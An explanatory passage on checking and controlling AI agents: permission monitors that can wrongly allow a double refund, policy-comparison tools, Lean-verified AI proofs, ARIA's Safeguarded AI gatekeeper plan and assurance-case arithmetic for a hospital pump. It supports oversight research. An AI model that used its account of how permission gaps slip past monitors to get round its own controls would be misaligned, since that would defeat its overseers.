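People responsible for an agent will need to change its permissions, and the effects can be surprising. Suppose a bank's agent has to refund Ahmed and Beth once each. Its first permission allows one refund to Beth, and its second allows one to Ahmed. For each refund, the monitor uses the first permission that fits.

Someone then extends the first permission to cover either customer. If the agent refunds Ahmed first, it uses up that permission and can no longer refund Beth, but it can refund Ahmed again. The broader permission can therefore block a legitimate refund and allow a double payment.

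Shivakumar and colleagues check whether a change preserves every sequence of actions that the application needs. In a test on 51 changes they wrote themselves, the method approved all 21 that preserved the necessary work and none of the 30 that did not. A second check is needed to detect new dangers. For example, raising a limit from one payment to two preserves all the old work but allows a duplicate payment.

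Commercial tools can make similar comparisons. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, gives the example of a rule that bars bulk discounts on limited-edition products. An employee adds a condition so that the ban applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, although the added condition may make it look stricter. The tool reports that the new policy is more permissive, so a manager can see the effect before approving it. AWS sells this product and gives no figures for how well it stops attacks.

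### Checking the result instead of the model

Mathematicians can trust a result from an AI model without trusting the model if an independent program checks the proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The agents showed that the equations describing how fluids flow can "blow up", meaning they can produce infinite speeds.

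OpenAI also published the proof in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that translating and checking it took AI another 17 hours, and that anyone can now run the check. Quanta Magazine writes that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that the result is correct. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem separately, also had proofs checked in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that other recent solutions found with AI also came with Lean proofs.

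Someone still has to read the theorem to know what has been proved. OpenAI's result, for example, starts with a fluid at rest. Such a fluid would stay at rest if nothing pushed it, so the theorem involves an outside force. A reader who thinks the fluid blows up by itself has misunderstood the theorem, even though the proof is correct.

People also have to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets users add their own axioms, and its "sorry" command stands in for a missing proof. Sankar and colleagues therefore use a script that rejects any theorem about their monitor if it relies on "sorry" or a nonstandard axiom.

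A successful check does not show that anyone understands the proof. The programme committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now requires a video of an author explaining each submission. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also raises questions of authorship and credit that cannot be settled by checking a proof in Lean.

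Understanding a proof matters when circumstances change. If a new power station invalidates one assumption behind a proof about an electricity grid, engineers need to understand the argument to know which safety claims it no longer supports.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to extend machine-checked proof to AI systems that act in the physical world. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's programme page. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, described the plan in the original 2024 thesis. It proposed a "gatekeeper" that would work as follows:

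1. AI models help experts write a world model, for example of an electricity grid, and a specification of acceptable risk. People audit every change.
2. Another AI model searches for a proof that a controller meets the specification, and a small verified program checks the proof.
3. Developers keep training the controller until such a proof succeeds, and only then put it into service.

One specification in the thesis allows at most a one in 10,000 probability that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Because of this comparison, a power cut that would have happened anyway does not count against the controller. The AI models that write the world model would be roughly as capable as people, so experts could follow their work, but the controller could be far more capable.

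Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate the method in at least one field and eventually build an international consensus that people should use frontier AI only with such guarantees. ARIA set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the necessary machine learning.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled that part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. ARIA would probably not have selected any of the teams competing for the money, and moved it to building better tools for modelling and proof, which any capable AI model could use.

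By May 2026, Nora Ammann was directing the programme. The new thesis gave a second reason for the change of direction: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Teams build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks it.

Ammann still wants to support physical systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. But the boldest part of the original plan was to train a highly capable controller until someone could prove it safe, and the change leaves that untested.

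Once AI writes the proofs, trust depends on the specifications, which Ammann wants people to audit. Their length varies greatly. Sankar and colleagues' rules for three customer-service businesses take up 583 lines, which people reviewed and corrected by hand. The full list of permissions for Alhindi's five agents and their supporting software takes up 60,207 lines. Few people could usefully read a list that long, so people need a program to look for dangerous combinations of permissions, and a short policy file that states what they intended.

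### Combining proofs, tests and inspection

A proof about the hospital's monitor can't show that the pump works or that the cap is safe for patients. The hospital needs to combine the proof with other evidence in a safety case, also called an assurance case. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes assurance cases as structured arguments that a system satisfies explicit safety claims.

Suppose the hospital claims the pump will not give a patient a dangerous overdose. Its case has four parts, each with a hypothetical probability of being false.

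| What must be true | Evidence | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor enforces the cap | Formal proof | 0.1% |
| The pump gives the dose on the monitor's list | Tests of the pump | 1% |
| The cap is safe for the intended patients | Clinical studies | 3% |
| Staff use the pump only for those patients | Inspection of hospital records | 2% |

The argument needs all four parts. Whether or not the parts are independent, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the individual chances, 6.1%, so the hospital can be at least 93.9% confident in the whole argument. A perfect proof would raise that figure only to 94%, while better clinical studies that reduced the 3% to 1% would raise it to 95.9%.

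The calculation is different when two arguments support the same claim and either would be enough. The hospital also wants to show that the learned controller rarely leaves patients in severe pain. One argument, based on tests with simulated patients, has a 10% chance of being wrong. Another, based on white-box inspection that suggests the controller responds to signs of pain, has a 20% chance of being wrong. If these failures were independent, the chance that both arguments are wrong would be 10% × 20%, or 2%.

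But suppose both arguments rely on the same patient records, and there is a 3% chance that those records are badly misleading. The chance that both arguments fail is then at least 3%. If their other possible errors are independent, that chance is about 4%. If the hospital knows nothing about how the errors are related, it can only say that the chance is at most 10%, so the inspection has not raised the confidence the hospital can guarantee.

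In practice, most of these probabilities would be expert judgements, so the calculation is more useful for finding weak parts of the case than for producing an exact final figure.

Staff can also check some assumptions while the system is in use. Ammann proposes monitors that compare new observations with the mathematical model of the system's surroundings. In the hospital, a scale could weigh the bag of painkiller and sound an alarm if the bag had lost more than the monitor's list accounts for. A nurse should then stop the pump, because the proof about the cap would no longer protect the patient.
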